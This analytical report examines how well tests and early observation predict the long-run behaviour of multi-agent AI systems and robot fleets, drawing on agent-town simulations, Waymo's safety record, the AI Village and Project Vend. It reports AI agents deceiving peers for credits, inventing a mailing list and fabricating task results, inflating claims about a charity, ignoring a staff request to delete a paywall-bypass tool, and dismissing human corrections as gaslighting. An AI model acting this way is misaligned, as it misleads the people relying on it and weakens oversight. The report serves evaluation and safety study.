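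Most important for the fourth premise, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent ranking did. This was true for all 13 models when the most popular songs were shown first, and for 12 of the 13 when the songs were in random order. As with the urn, someone who watched the start of a run could forecast the rest better than someone who knew only how good the songs were. If the insurer's agents recommended garages to customers and could see how often each had been recommended, a mediocre garage with a lucky first week could stay near the top for months. The insurer couldn't have predicted the favourite before the launch, but it could probably identify it soon afterwards.

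### Five worlds of ten agents

Most company systems have more than one number to forecast, and their agents can do more than choose from a list. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) simulated a town in which ten agents could talk, publish, trade, vote and change the town's rules. Each agent had more than 120 tools and kept memories throughout the run. Each agent's energy fell constantly, and the agent "died" if it ran out. Recharging cost credits, which agents could earn by persuading the others to vote them a grant.

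The researchers ran five such towns for 15 days with the same roles, starting resources and rules. Each of four towns used a different model, and the fifth used all four. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but nothing enforced them. The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's own account, *Emergence World*, and the other figures come from the paper.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Recorded crimes | Votes | Deceptions verified against records |
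|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 18 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | Few proposals before all agents died | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | None | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most of any world, about 55% in favour | 12 |

All the Grok agents died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules but neglected to keep themselves alive, and all died within seven days. The crime totals are approximate. For the mixed world, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations instead of 352. It also lists 28 acts of arson for one agent, Flora, while an appendix lists 56.

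A model's behaviour in a world where every agent ran on it was a poor guide to its behaviour in a world with several models. Grok agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions in the Grok world but in only 0.4% in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the mostly law-abiding agents around them restrained them. But the Grok agents' roles also differed between the two worlds. The Grok world included Anchor, a "conflict mediator" instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. In the mixed world, Anchor ran on Gemini, and the three Grok agents had other roles. Anchor's role can't explain the whole drop, since Kade, a risk researcher with no instruction to fight, broke rules in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok. A fairer test would compare the same three roles in both worlds over several runs.

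Knowing an agent's model and role wasn't enough to predict its behavior either. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's breakdown of the mixed world. Anchor, which ran on the same model and had the most aggressive instructions, committed three.

The two Claude agents in the mixed world also committed three violations, all by Kade, whereas they committed none in the Claude world. Emergence AI presents this as a sign that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their peers, but the counts alone are weak evidence for that. Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude world without a violation, which by the rule of three is compatible with a violation rate of up to 0.16%, higher than its 0.07% rate in the mixed world. The timing is more informative. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice on day 10, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and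 the library twice each. Nobody in the Claude world committed arson, so that world could not have shown how Claude would respond to it.

### The world without crimes had the most verified lies

Fortune (2026) described the Claude world as a largely stable democratic society with zero crime. The crime count includes only punches, thefts and arson, which agents commit with special tools. Agents can lie without a special tool, so Akkil and colleagues had an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 recorded actions and flag possible deception. They then checked each flag against the credit ledger, the voting records and the action log.

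In the typical lie in the Claude world, an agent told one colleague after another that it had no credits and would shut down unless they sent it a credit, while the ledger showed that it had credits to spend. The check confirmed 18 such messages. The researchers set aside another 11 flags, which came from declared experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how the others would react.

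Across all five worlds, the check confirmed only 39 of the judge's 81 flags as deception. Of the other 42, 11 came from experiments, 14 were false alarms and 17 could not be verified. In one false alarm, the judge had flagged a Gemini agent for inventing a theft and an act of arson that had really happened. Before the check, the Claude and mixed worlds looked about equally dishonest, with 29 and 28 flags, but the check confirmed 18 deceptions in the Claude world and 12 in the mixed world.

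The Claude world's lead in deception is smaller than it looks. All 29 flags came from about six episodes, because the judge counted one false claim sent to five agents as five. The Claude agents also had more time to lie. Their 18 confirmed deceptions come to 0.12 per agent per day, compared with at least 0.10 in the Grok world, where ten agents lasted at most four days. The judge may also have missed some lies, especially in the Gemini world, where it was grading models from its own family. Still, the crime count would have given an observer no warning of the deception. An insurer could make the same mistake if it predicted whether the agents in its pipeline would be honest from how well they had kept to payment limits.

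### What the first week revealed

Akkil and colleagues write that the outcomes of the worlds were essentially fixed within the first week, and that early warning therefore looks achievable. For the Grok and GPT-5-mini worlds this is true only because they had ended by then. The claim is really tested by the three worlds that continued, and the LLM judge's daily counts make a rough test possible. They cover 17 calendar dates and include false alarms, failed attempts and agents' mentions of earlier crimes. A simple forecaster could have assumed on day 7 that flags would keep coming at the same average rate:

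| World | Flags by day 7 | Forecast for day 17 | Actual count on day 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Gemini | 249 | 605 | 1,018 |
| Mixed | 127 | 308 | 600 |

The three worlds ranked in the same order on day 7 as at the end, so the first week showed which would be the most violent and which the calmest. But the forecasts for the Gemini and mixed worlds were 40% to 50% too low. After a week, the Claude world had a clean record on both crime and honesty, but only the crime record stayed clean. The judge first flagged dishonesty there on day 10.

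The mixed world also changed course in the second week, when its crime count levelled off after rising steeply until day 11. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, and they treat the shape of this curve as the main evidence that agents influence one another's norms. A simpler explanation, found in the company's account, is that seven of the ten agents had died. Mira, one of the two worst offenders, had cast the deciding vote for its own removal. That would have been hard to forecast from the first week's crime figures.

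No one wrote down a forecast on day 7 and checked it later. The researchers also assigned the outcome labels themselves and applied them loosely. They define a world as collapsed if fewer than half of its agents are still operating before the end, which would include the GPT-5-mini and mixed worlds. But they labelled the GPT-5-mini world "dysfunction", a category that requires an intact population.

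Emergence AI draws a gloomier conclusion from the same worlds. It says agent societies reach tipping points so suddenly that monitoring and intervention may come too late. Five reported runs are too few to establish a general pattern, but the Grok world does show the problem, because it failed in four days and a forecast that needs a week of data would have come too late.

### Limits of the five worlds

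Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and report that its general behaviour was consistent, but they publish only one run per world and give no figures for how much the runs varied. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the difference between 183 and 683 crimes is due to the models rather than chance. All four models were low-cost versions, and their makers' best models might behave differently.

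The researchers also designed the town to tempt its agents, supplying tools for punching, stealing and arson to create moral dilemmas. Each agent had a need for influence, and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to satisfy it, but added that physical violence was criminal. The researchers described the arson tool as reserved for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A claims agent has no such tools or hints, so the crime counts can't be used to estimate what it would do.

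Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the findings. Verdict describes it as an agentic AI startup and reports that its study highlights a need for stronger guardrails "grounded in formal verification". The data may still be right, and the researchers published their logs and prompts, so others can look for different explanations.

### What 95 repeat runs changed

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) used those materials to build a similar town and ran it 95 times, including 16 pilot runs. The original software was not public, so they had to fill some gaps. Their version had ten agents with the original roles but only 39 tools. Each main run lasted two or three simulated days, and energy fell five times as fast. Every agent ran on a newer Grok model because xAI had retired the original one.

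The repetition supported the broad claim that Grok agents do badly when nothing enforces the rules. None of the six such runs in the first study met the researchers' standard for a stable society. But the repetition also pointed to a different likely explanation. In the three runs closest to the original design, seven agents survived in the world with the most crimes, 33, while only two or three survived in the worlds with zero and four crimes. Agents died because they ran out of energy, often while they still had credits to recharge with. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found signs of the same problem in the logs of the original Grok world, so its agents may have died from the same basic neglect as the GPT-5-mini agents, and the fighting may have had little to do with their deaths.

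For their second study, the researchers made it harder to die by accident and compared ways of punishing crime. In one version of the town, victims and witnesses could report a crime, but the report led to a penalty only some of the time. In another, a signed record of every action proved each genuine report. With five runs of each version, the numbers of crimes were:

| Version | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Total |
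|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain proof | 21 | 68 | 46 | 67 | 65 | 267 |
| Certain proof | 123 | 89 | 13 | 33 | 2 | 260 |

Over all five pairs of runs, total crime was almost equal with and without certain proof, but a conclusion drawn from a single pair could be wrong. Crime was six times as common with certain proof in the first pair, and nearly absent with it in the last. The original comparison of models used five worlds with one published run each, so it could contain similar errors.

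It was much easier to forecast which agent would commit the most crimes than how many crimes there would be. Anchor committed 90% of all crimes in the second study and 86% in the third. Anyone who had read the agents' instructions could have guessed before the first run that Anchor would commit the most. That guess would have been wrong in the original mixed world, where Anchor ran on Gemini and behaved fairly well, so a good forecast has to consider both the instructions and the model that follows them. The only exact forecast that held in every run was that there would be no crimes when the software blocked the crime tools.

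The amount of crime in these studies is partly the researchers' choice, because they first adjusted the rewards for crime until a pilot world produced at least ten crimes a day. Most of the crimes were threats, the mildest kind. Two of the three authors designed the record-keeping protocol that the studies tested, and all three designed the rules it enforces, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run. None of these limitations explains why runs with identical settings differed so much.

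### Which forecasts have support

Forecasts of the type of outcome, such as "these agents will not form a stable society" or "customers will get their goods", have some support because they held up when researchers repeated the runs. But if three independent runs all end the same way, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one ends differently is still 63%, by the same calculation as for clean tests. The bound falls to 39% after six matching runs and to 5% after 59. Several runs of each Emergence World town were reportedly broadly consistent, but this is limited evidence unless there were dozens of runs of each.

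A range is often more useful to a company, which can get one by repeating the run. If the runs are independent and identical in design, the chance that the next result falls outside the range of the first $n$ is $2/(n+1)$. The five runs with certain proof gave between 2 and 123 crimes, so a sixth would have a one-in-three chance of falling outside even that wide range. With 19 runs, the chance drops to 10%.

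No experiment covered here supports a precise forecast of a single run before it starts. Even Artificial Societies, a London company that sells forecasts from simulated societies, models trends in the group instead of individual interactions between agents, according to James He, one of its founders, who spoke to Shaastra for *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026).

Once a run is under way, how well its outcome can be predicted depends on what drives it. Where agents copy earlier choices, as in the song experiment, the first few dozen choices can reveal a good deal about the outcome. Copying may be common. Deepak Akkil told Shaastra that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crimes spread in the same way. But early data did not reveal the lies that began on day 10 in the Claude world or the deaths that changed the mixed one. The fourth premise is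 too strong as a general rule, because early observation can narrow the range of outcomes considerably but can't rule out behaviour that has not yet appeared.

Before launching the pipeline, the insurer could make 19 copies with the same starting notes, run each through the same six months of simulated claims, and record the wrong payments and rejected claims in each. If the results were close together, it could plan around their range. If one copy went badly wrong, the insurer would know that its single live pipeline might do the same, and it could look through that copy's notes for the earliest sign of trouble. The range would cover only differences due to chance, not the effect of a software update in April.

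## Robots: what physical fleets add

When agents control robots, many tests become slower or impossible, and new kinds of failure appear. A warehouse operator can't copy its robots, floors and staff the way an insurer can make 19 copies of a pipeline that consists of software and files. The operator can simulate them, but a simulator leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of, such as a wet floor by the loading door.

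### Wear, and actions that nobody can undo

Many robots estimate how far they have travelled by counting wheel turns. If the wheels wear down by 1%, the robot travels 1% less than it calculates, so after 50 metres its estimated position is half a metre wrong. Its software hasn't changed and would still pass all its tests. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple partial remedy from a European project whose robots patrolled offices and helped in a care home. Each robot reset its position whenever it docked to charge, so errors could build up only between charges.

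Wear also undermines the assumption of a constant failure rate. Robots bought together are all new during the acceptance test, and their joints may all wear out at about the same time, so a good first month is weak evidence about month 18. But wear is easier to manage than drift in an agent's notes, because technicians can measure a wheel and replace it on a schedule.

Robots can cause harm that nobody can undo, such as a crushed hand, whereas an insurer can ask for a wrong payment back. Self-correction greatly improves an agent's chances on a long job, but it helps a robot only with errors that can still be reversed. A robot can try again after failing to pick up a box, but not after dropping one full of glass. Stopping to ask a person is nearly always safe for a payment agent, but it can be dangerous for a self-driving car in a freeway lane.

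Physical tests are also slow. The insurer could run 270,000 test claims on many copies of its pipeline at once. If a warehouse trip takes two minutes, one robot would need just over a year of nonstop driving to make 270,000 trips.

### Sites that change

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California restricted the service after incidents involving roadworks in May 2026. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles also cited a car that tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. On November 11, the department barred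 Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo again paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

Nobody was hurt, and Waymo said there were no collisions. But the corrections after May had not solved the problem. A closure can change a familiar road overnight, so a car's good record on that road may no longer apply. Errors by a few cars also stopped freeway service everywhere.

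Waymo notes that the cities in its safety data have no appreciable snowfall, so even a year of good results there would help little in predicting how the cars would handle a Boston winter.

### Two robots and one aisle

Suppose a warehouse aisle is too narrow for two robots to pass each other and takes 30 seconds to cross. Robots A and B follow the same rules: they enter if their end of the aisle is clear, never drive into an occupied space, and never reverse. A enters from the west. Ten seconds later, B finds the east end clear and enters too. They meet inside the aisle and stop, each waiting for the other to move. Both have followed their rules correctly, but they are in a deadlock that will last until a person intervenes.

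A test with one robot can't reveal this fault, because nothing comes the other way and A crosses successfully every time. Even 1,000 such crossings would be evidence only about an aisle with no other robot in it.

A short test with both robots could also miss the deadlock. The robots deadlock when they enter the aisle from opposite ends within 30 seconds of each other. If each crosses twice an hour, once in each direction and at random times, this happens about once in 30 hours. Going from two robots to 20 raises the number of pairs that can meet from one to 190, so deadlocks become 190 times as frequent and the first comes after about ten minutes on average.

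Traffic software can prevent the deadlock by reserving the whole aisle for one robot at a time, but this causes congestion. The aisle can then handle at most 120 crossings an hour. Twenty robots need only 40, but 60 robots need all 120, and because they arrive at random, the queues would become very long. One-way aisles prevent head-on meetings, but if robots fill a loop of one-way aisles, each can end up waiting for the one ahead. The operator therefore has to test the traffic rules with as many robots as it plans to run. Simulation is well suited to this because deadlock depends more on timing and layout than on fine physical detail.

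### How many miles would be enough

Road deaths are so rare that even large fleets have difficulty driving enough miles to measure their death rate. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel $3/(1.09\times10^{-8}) \approx 275$ million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

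Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. To detect a death rate 20% below the human one, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success, the cars would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury, or about two months of driving, would be enough to show that the injury rate is no worse than the reported human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test-driving alone before they put cars on sale.

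Like Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the calculation ignores what people already know about the system. A researcher who had revisited the problem with colleagues objected to the calculation for that reason in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, but agreed that strong claims remain hard to prove.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, driving that far would result in about three deaths. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven far enough to detect a significant difference from the human rate.

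The figures for less extreme harm are strong. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

| Outcome | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |

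The top row is based on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, chance could have put the count well above or below Waymo's long-run average. But even if that average were nine crashes over this distance, about the top of the 95% range, it would still be roughly 85% below the human figure.

Waymo published these figures itself, but it used crash reports required by federal rules and released the data so that others could check the results. An independent study of about 50 million miles, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception, so the average may not hold at every site. Crash counts that ignore mileage can make safety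 appear to worsen when it is improving. Enrico's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell.

The record addresses the exposure premise better than any evidence from office agents, because so many cars contribute to it at once. It is less useful for predicting how next year's cars will behave. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it gives no information about the freeway roadworks. The miles also come from many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, told Sataua that these constant changes make firm conclusions difficult. Waymo replies that pooling versions is normal in vehicle safety research and that most of the miles are recent.

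Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles by the end of March and added about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, a single version of the software would need more than 16 months to drive 275 million miles. Waymo instead evaluates each new version before release, then uses the crash record to check that this process works. It also simulates past crashes. In simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

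### A power cut that stopped many cars at once

On December 20, 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo cars froze mid-ride across the city and disrupted traffic (Fortune, 2025). Police and fire crews were directing traffic by hand, and Waymo worked with the city to retrieve stalled cars or move them to the side of the road (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Waymo resumed normal service the next evening.

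Waymo's cars had a rule to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they followed it at about 7,000 lights that day. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) explains that a car would also occasionally ask a person to confirm the safest choice. This is a sensible precaution on a normal day, but during the power cut so many cars asked at once that a backlog of requests built up. The power cut also took out mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block streets after an earthquake or a fire.

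Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten people support 800 cars and take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 1,200 an hour. On a normal day, each car asks about once an hour, and the staff have time to spare. In a blackout, each car needs an answer after every ten minutes of driving. The staff can still answer only 1,200 an hour, so each car gets one answer every 40 minutes. A typical car then drives for ten minutes and stands still for thirty. Testing one car in a blackout would not reveal this delay, because that car would get its answer in 30 seconds.

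This is another form of the deadlock problem, in which the scarce resource is the staff's time instead of the aisle. It also shows why miles can be the wrong measure of experience. If 800 cars go through the same blackout, the company has observed only one blackout. A record of 271 million miles may include very few such events, and the rule of three applies to the number of events.

Waymo responded by updating the software across its fleet. Such an update can fix or introduce a fault in every car at once, so it is safer to update a small part of the fleet first. However, the blackout problem would not have appeared in a small group of cars.

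### Long runs indoors

Robotics researchers were studying long deployments well before language models could direct a robot. Two projects of the 2010s reached large totals in different ways. Hawes and colleagues give these figures for their own robots and for the CoBots, a group of office robots from another project:

| | CoBots | STRANDS |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Three years | 104 days over four deployments |
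| Distance | 1,006 km | 116 km |
| Separate runs | 3,199 | 43 |
| Average run | 23 minutes | 58 hours |

The four CoBots covered almost nine times the distance, but they couldn't charge themselves, so each run ended within hours. Their record is therefore strong evidence about short trips but much weaker evidence about the faults STRANDS was meant to find, which appear only after days of continuous operation.

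In 2014 the STRANDS team aimed for 15 days without a breakdown or a visit from an expert, and managed seven days. Most failures happened because programs on the robot crashed or deadlocked. After the team made the software more robust, one robot ran for 28 days in an office in 2015, until its motors stopped responding to commands. Only two of the seven runs that year ended because of bugs in the team's own software. Four ended because of problems with other software or hardware, such as USB drivers and power cables, and one ended because a decorator switched the robot off.

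The robots still needed human help during the 28 days. If a robot bumped into something, a safety switch cut its motors, and it had to ask people nearby to push it clear. This help didn't count as an expert visit. Across both 2015 deployments, the robots made 2,288 attempts to recover from navigation problems, about 37 a day, of which 900 succeeded. When a robot got stuck on carpet, only 16 of 263 attempts worked. Reports of long autonomous runs are therefore hard to compare without each one's definition of an intervention.

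*Sobi* (Stuede, Westermann and colleagues, 2021) describes a later robot guide that patrolled 66.6 km indoors in 16 days, with a monitoring system that restarted failed components. In 2021, a run of that length was still worth reporting as a first result.

Commercial fleets are far larger, but companies publish less about their failures. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot and that a new AI model for routing them would cut travel time by 10%. A fleet of that size suggests that traffic software can keep congestion manageable, but the total doesn't show how often staff have to free a stuck robot. Factory humanoids have much shorter records. Figure, which makes them, reported in November 2025 that its robots had worked at a BMW plant in South Carolina for 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours. The forearm was the part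 that failed most often. The robots repeated one task, so their record is better evidence about wear than about how a humanoid would handle varied work.

### Robots directed by language models

The STRANDS robots and CoBots used conventional planners, which choose routes and schedule tasks by fixed procedures. Waymo's cars use learned models, but as parts of a system built only for driving. Some newer systems use a general language model to decide what the robots should do. Long-run evidence about these systems seems scarce, and the long records of conventional fleets can't replace it, because those fleets had no language model that could misread a request or store a misleading note.

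*A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (Astribot Team, 2026) introduces one such system, PHILIA. A language-model agent talks to the user, remembers preferences and splits a request into steps, such as finding a backpack and packing it. Separate software on each robot handles movement and balance. Before a robot moves, the system checks that the user has permission and that the robot is ready, and it allows only one movement task per robot at a time. A stop command goes directly to the robot, without waiting for the agent to plan.

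Like a payment limit in finance software, these checks work even if the agent makes a mistake, but they can't detect whether it has chosen the right object. The design also lets engineers improve a robot's movement software without changing the agent's commands. "Pick up the cup" could then produce a different grip next month even if the agent hasn't changed, so a company would need to repeat its tests after updating either the agent or the movement software. The Astribot team demonstrates PHILIA on household tasks. Demonstrations can show that the design works, but estimating how often it would fail over several months requires a long record of use.

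*Sustained Heterogeneity* (Qi and Guan, 2026) offers some evidence about groups from a simulation of 22 cars on a circular road 230 metres long. In a 2008 experiment, human drivers on a similar road produced stop-and-go waves, braking and speeding up again although nothing blocked the road. In the simulation, the language model GLM-4-Flash chose a change of speed for some of the cars every half second. The other cars followed a standard formula, and separate software prevented collisions.

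With 22 cars, waves appeared once the model drove five of them (about 23%). With ten cars, no waves appeared however many the model drove. Adding random noise to formula-driven cars didn't reproduce the effect, and making the model's choices more or less random changed it by only about 8%. Safety came up consistently in the model's written reasoning, but the model still set different speeds for different cars, and the cars behind had to react.

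The simulation used one small model, three runs per setting and five minutes of simulated driving per run. Simulating five minutes with the model controlling every car took an estimated 10 to 15 hours, so the same setup is too slow to drive real cars. Having the model set only general targets, as in PHILIA, would probably smooth out much of the variation. But the threshold matters for any company that plans to expand a fleet gradually, because a tester on the crowded road could have added four model-driven cars without seeing the waves that would start with the fifth.

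## What deployments lasting weeks and months have shown

Software-only agents have no public record comparable to Waymo's 271 million miles. The longest records come from a public experiment, a few small shops and a study of older pricing software. All of them cover live use, but they differ in who observed them and how strong the evidence is.

| System | Length | Agents | Observer | Outcome | What it can prove |
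|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | Since April 2025 | 4 at first, later 27 | Its organisers, with public logs | Agents spread invented facts; later agents corrected more of them | That a failure can happen, not how often |
| Project Vend, phase one | One month | 1 | The companies running it | Lost money | One model's weaknesses in one shop |
| Project Vend, phase two | Several months | 3 | The same companies | Mostly profitable | That the new set-up did better, not why |
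| Andon Labs' shop and café | Since spring 2026 | A lead agent and sub-agents at each | Andon Labs and reporters | Both opened; both made ordering mistakes | That agents can open a shop and hire staff, not that it pays |
| Personal agents in a Californian community | Four weeks | 239 | Its organisers | 147 accepted introductions | That people will use such agents |
| OpenAI's agents under evaluation | Days | About 1,200 | Outside investigators | Attack on another company | That large groups can coordinate harm |
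| German petrol stations | Before and after 2017 | Pricing software, not language models | Independent economists | Higher margins where both rivals adopted | A slow effect of interaction, on average |

### The AI Village

In the AI Village, agents from competing companies work together in public. AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI can do, has run it every weekday since 1 April 2025. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Google account, and that all of them share a group chat. Staff usually set a new goal each week, such as organising an event or selling merchandise, and send one to four further messages to steer the agents.

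After every 40 actions, the software prompts an agent to write notes on what to remember, then restarts it with a fresh context. When the notes get too long, the agent shortens them. The notes carry over from one goal to the next, so the Village combines memory, compaction and interaction for longer than any laboratory test has. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a history of one agent, shows that the group was still working after 11 November 2026, more than 19 months after it began.

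However, the agents have done less than the length of the deployment suggests, because they ran for only part of each day. At first, four agents worked two hours a day. A little over a year later, Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, counted 27 agents working eight hours a day. According to AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the longest-serving agent, retired after 293 days but had worked only 928 hours. A claims pipeline that ran day and night would reach that total in less than six weeks.

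### Four days looking for a list that never existed

In spring 2025 the agents decided to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in San Francisco. OpenAI's o3 was assigned to find a venue. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, o3 invented a budget and a phone, and then a mailing list of 93 people. It told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look up the list. Claude took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name.

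All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts. Several people told them repeatedly that the list had never existed, but the agents kept searching. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and got the addresses of the agents and the help desk. The agents eventually accepted that there was no list. They still held the event, and 23 people came.

Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, puts the loss at more than eight hours, about all the time the agents had in those four days at two hours a day. Tekofsky attributes it to the other agents' readiness to agree with o3, which can lead agents to accept an invented file as real. The AI Village account adds that the agents tended to write such claims into their memories. A person who corrected them in the chat therefore also had to counter the notes each agent read at the start of the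 next session.

Sometimes a correction made matters worse. Kozobarich describes an incident in which agents spent a day looking for an invented document and, when people told them it didn't exist, took this for gaslighting. An agent later wrote in its history of the Village that this was the moment when the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". In a game where some agents were secretly saboteurs, the group voted out an agent that had suffered a technical fault. A staff member confirmed the next day that the fault was real, but the group let its vote stand, and one agent recorded in its memory that the agent voted out had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

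Another false claim grew throughout a project. The agents offered charities a web page they had built to help people check whether they qualified for benefits. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated refusal. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that their page was useful, and noted that future messages should mention it. Kozobarich reports that by the end of the project they were telling people that Heifer's staff used the page to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails during this project and a later one on game development. Most contained invented claims, though only a few dozen reached a real address.

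A test of one early email might have found a small exaggeration. The larger lie depended on agents reading and improving their own notes, which is the memory drift that the insurer has to worry about. But Tekofsky calls these events "existence proofs", because the Village has only one copy of each agent, with one history. That isn't enough to tell whether a second copy of o3 would have invented a list, or whether fresh copies of the other agents would have believed in it.

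### Newer agents in the Village

Some of these failures disappeared with better models. Tekofsky notes that GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of inventing resources, and that agents in late 2025 stayed on task longer. The staff removed o3 after it had repeatedly given false information for months.

For four months from 6 July 2026, the agents pursued individual goals with little human involvement. AI Digest has published a summary of this period, written by Claude Sonnet 5.5, that may contain errors. The most productive agent, Claude Opus 5, disproved about 480 mathematical conjectures and retracted 15 results that turned out to be wrong. Other agents often found its mistakes within minutes. In one case, four agents ran its checking program and noticed nothing wrong, but two agents that read the code found two defects. The four runs were not independent checks because they all used the same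 program.

Mutual correction worked less well where success was harder to measure. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose goal was to build relationships with other agents, reported seven comments from the maintainers of software projects. In mid-September Claude Opus 4.8 discovered that the comments had never appeared. One of DeepSeek's tools had stopped working without an error message, and DeepSeek had invented the results. DeepSeek lowered its own success score from 98.2 to about 30. A month later, it spent nearly seven hours waiting for an email confirmation and then declared its goal "fully achieved".

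A group of agents can also correct a member's false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro believed for weeks that an enemy was sabotaging its computer, until the staff asked all the agents to help it in June 2026. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that they persuaded it to run network tests, which disproved the idea, and that it withdrew the claim the same afternoon.

Many agents kept producing work long after it had stopped being useful. By November 2026 one had logged 54,000 "jobs", and two others had filled a book with more than 4,600 poems. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports an earlier example from a small blogging site for agents, where Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. A manager who judged these agents by their activity would have overrated them.

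The agents did not always respond to people's instructions or follow them. In early November a staff member asked Kimi K3 to delete a tool it had built to get around paywalls. The summary lists four messages about this over four days and no reply from the agent, but doesn't show whether it kept using the tool. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused repeated instructions to post on a certain website. Another agent and a human helper traced the refusal to a rule in Claude Haiku 5.5's system prompt, so the operators had given it conflicting instructions.

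The Village also repeated its goal of raising money for charity after a year. Agents raised about 2,000 dollars in 2025 but only 510 dollars in 2026, although the later agents were far more capable. Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to the loss of human interest. In 2025 the public could join the chat and help, and an AI fundraiser was still a novelty. The lower total is therefore not evidence that the agents had got worse.

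### Project Vend, phase by phase

Project Vend has a simpler measure of success, which is whether a shop makes money. In phase one, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, set the prices and managed the stock. The Decoder reports that over a month, Claudius sold goods below cost and gave too many discounts. Employees also talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and for a while it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

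For phase two the companies replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave Claudius better tools for searching the web and tracking stock and customers. They also added an agent for merchandise, Clothius, and a managing agent, Seymour Cash, which set business goals and approved Claudius's plans. According to The Decoder, the shop became profitable and weeks with negative margins largely disappeared. The business also expanded to New York and London.

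The managing agent, Seymour Cash, seems to have contributed little to this. Anthropic reported that discounts fell by about 80% after it started, but also that it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. A manager with the same training in helpfulness may well be as lenient as the shopkeeper, just as two claims agents can miss the same problem. xskill's *Project Vend*, a summary of Anthropic's account, adds that fixed procedures and price checks helped more than pressure did. But the models, tools and managers all changed together, so we can't tell from the profits how much each contributed. To measure the managing agent's effect, the companies would have had to run the same shop with and without it.

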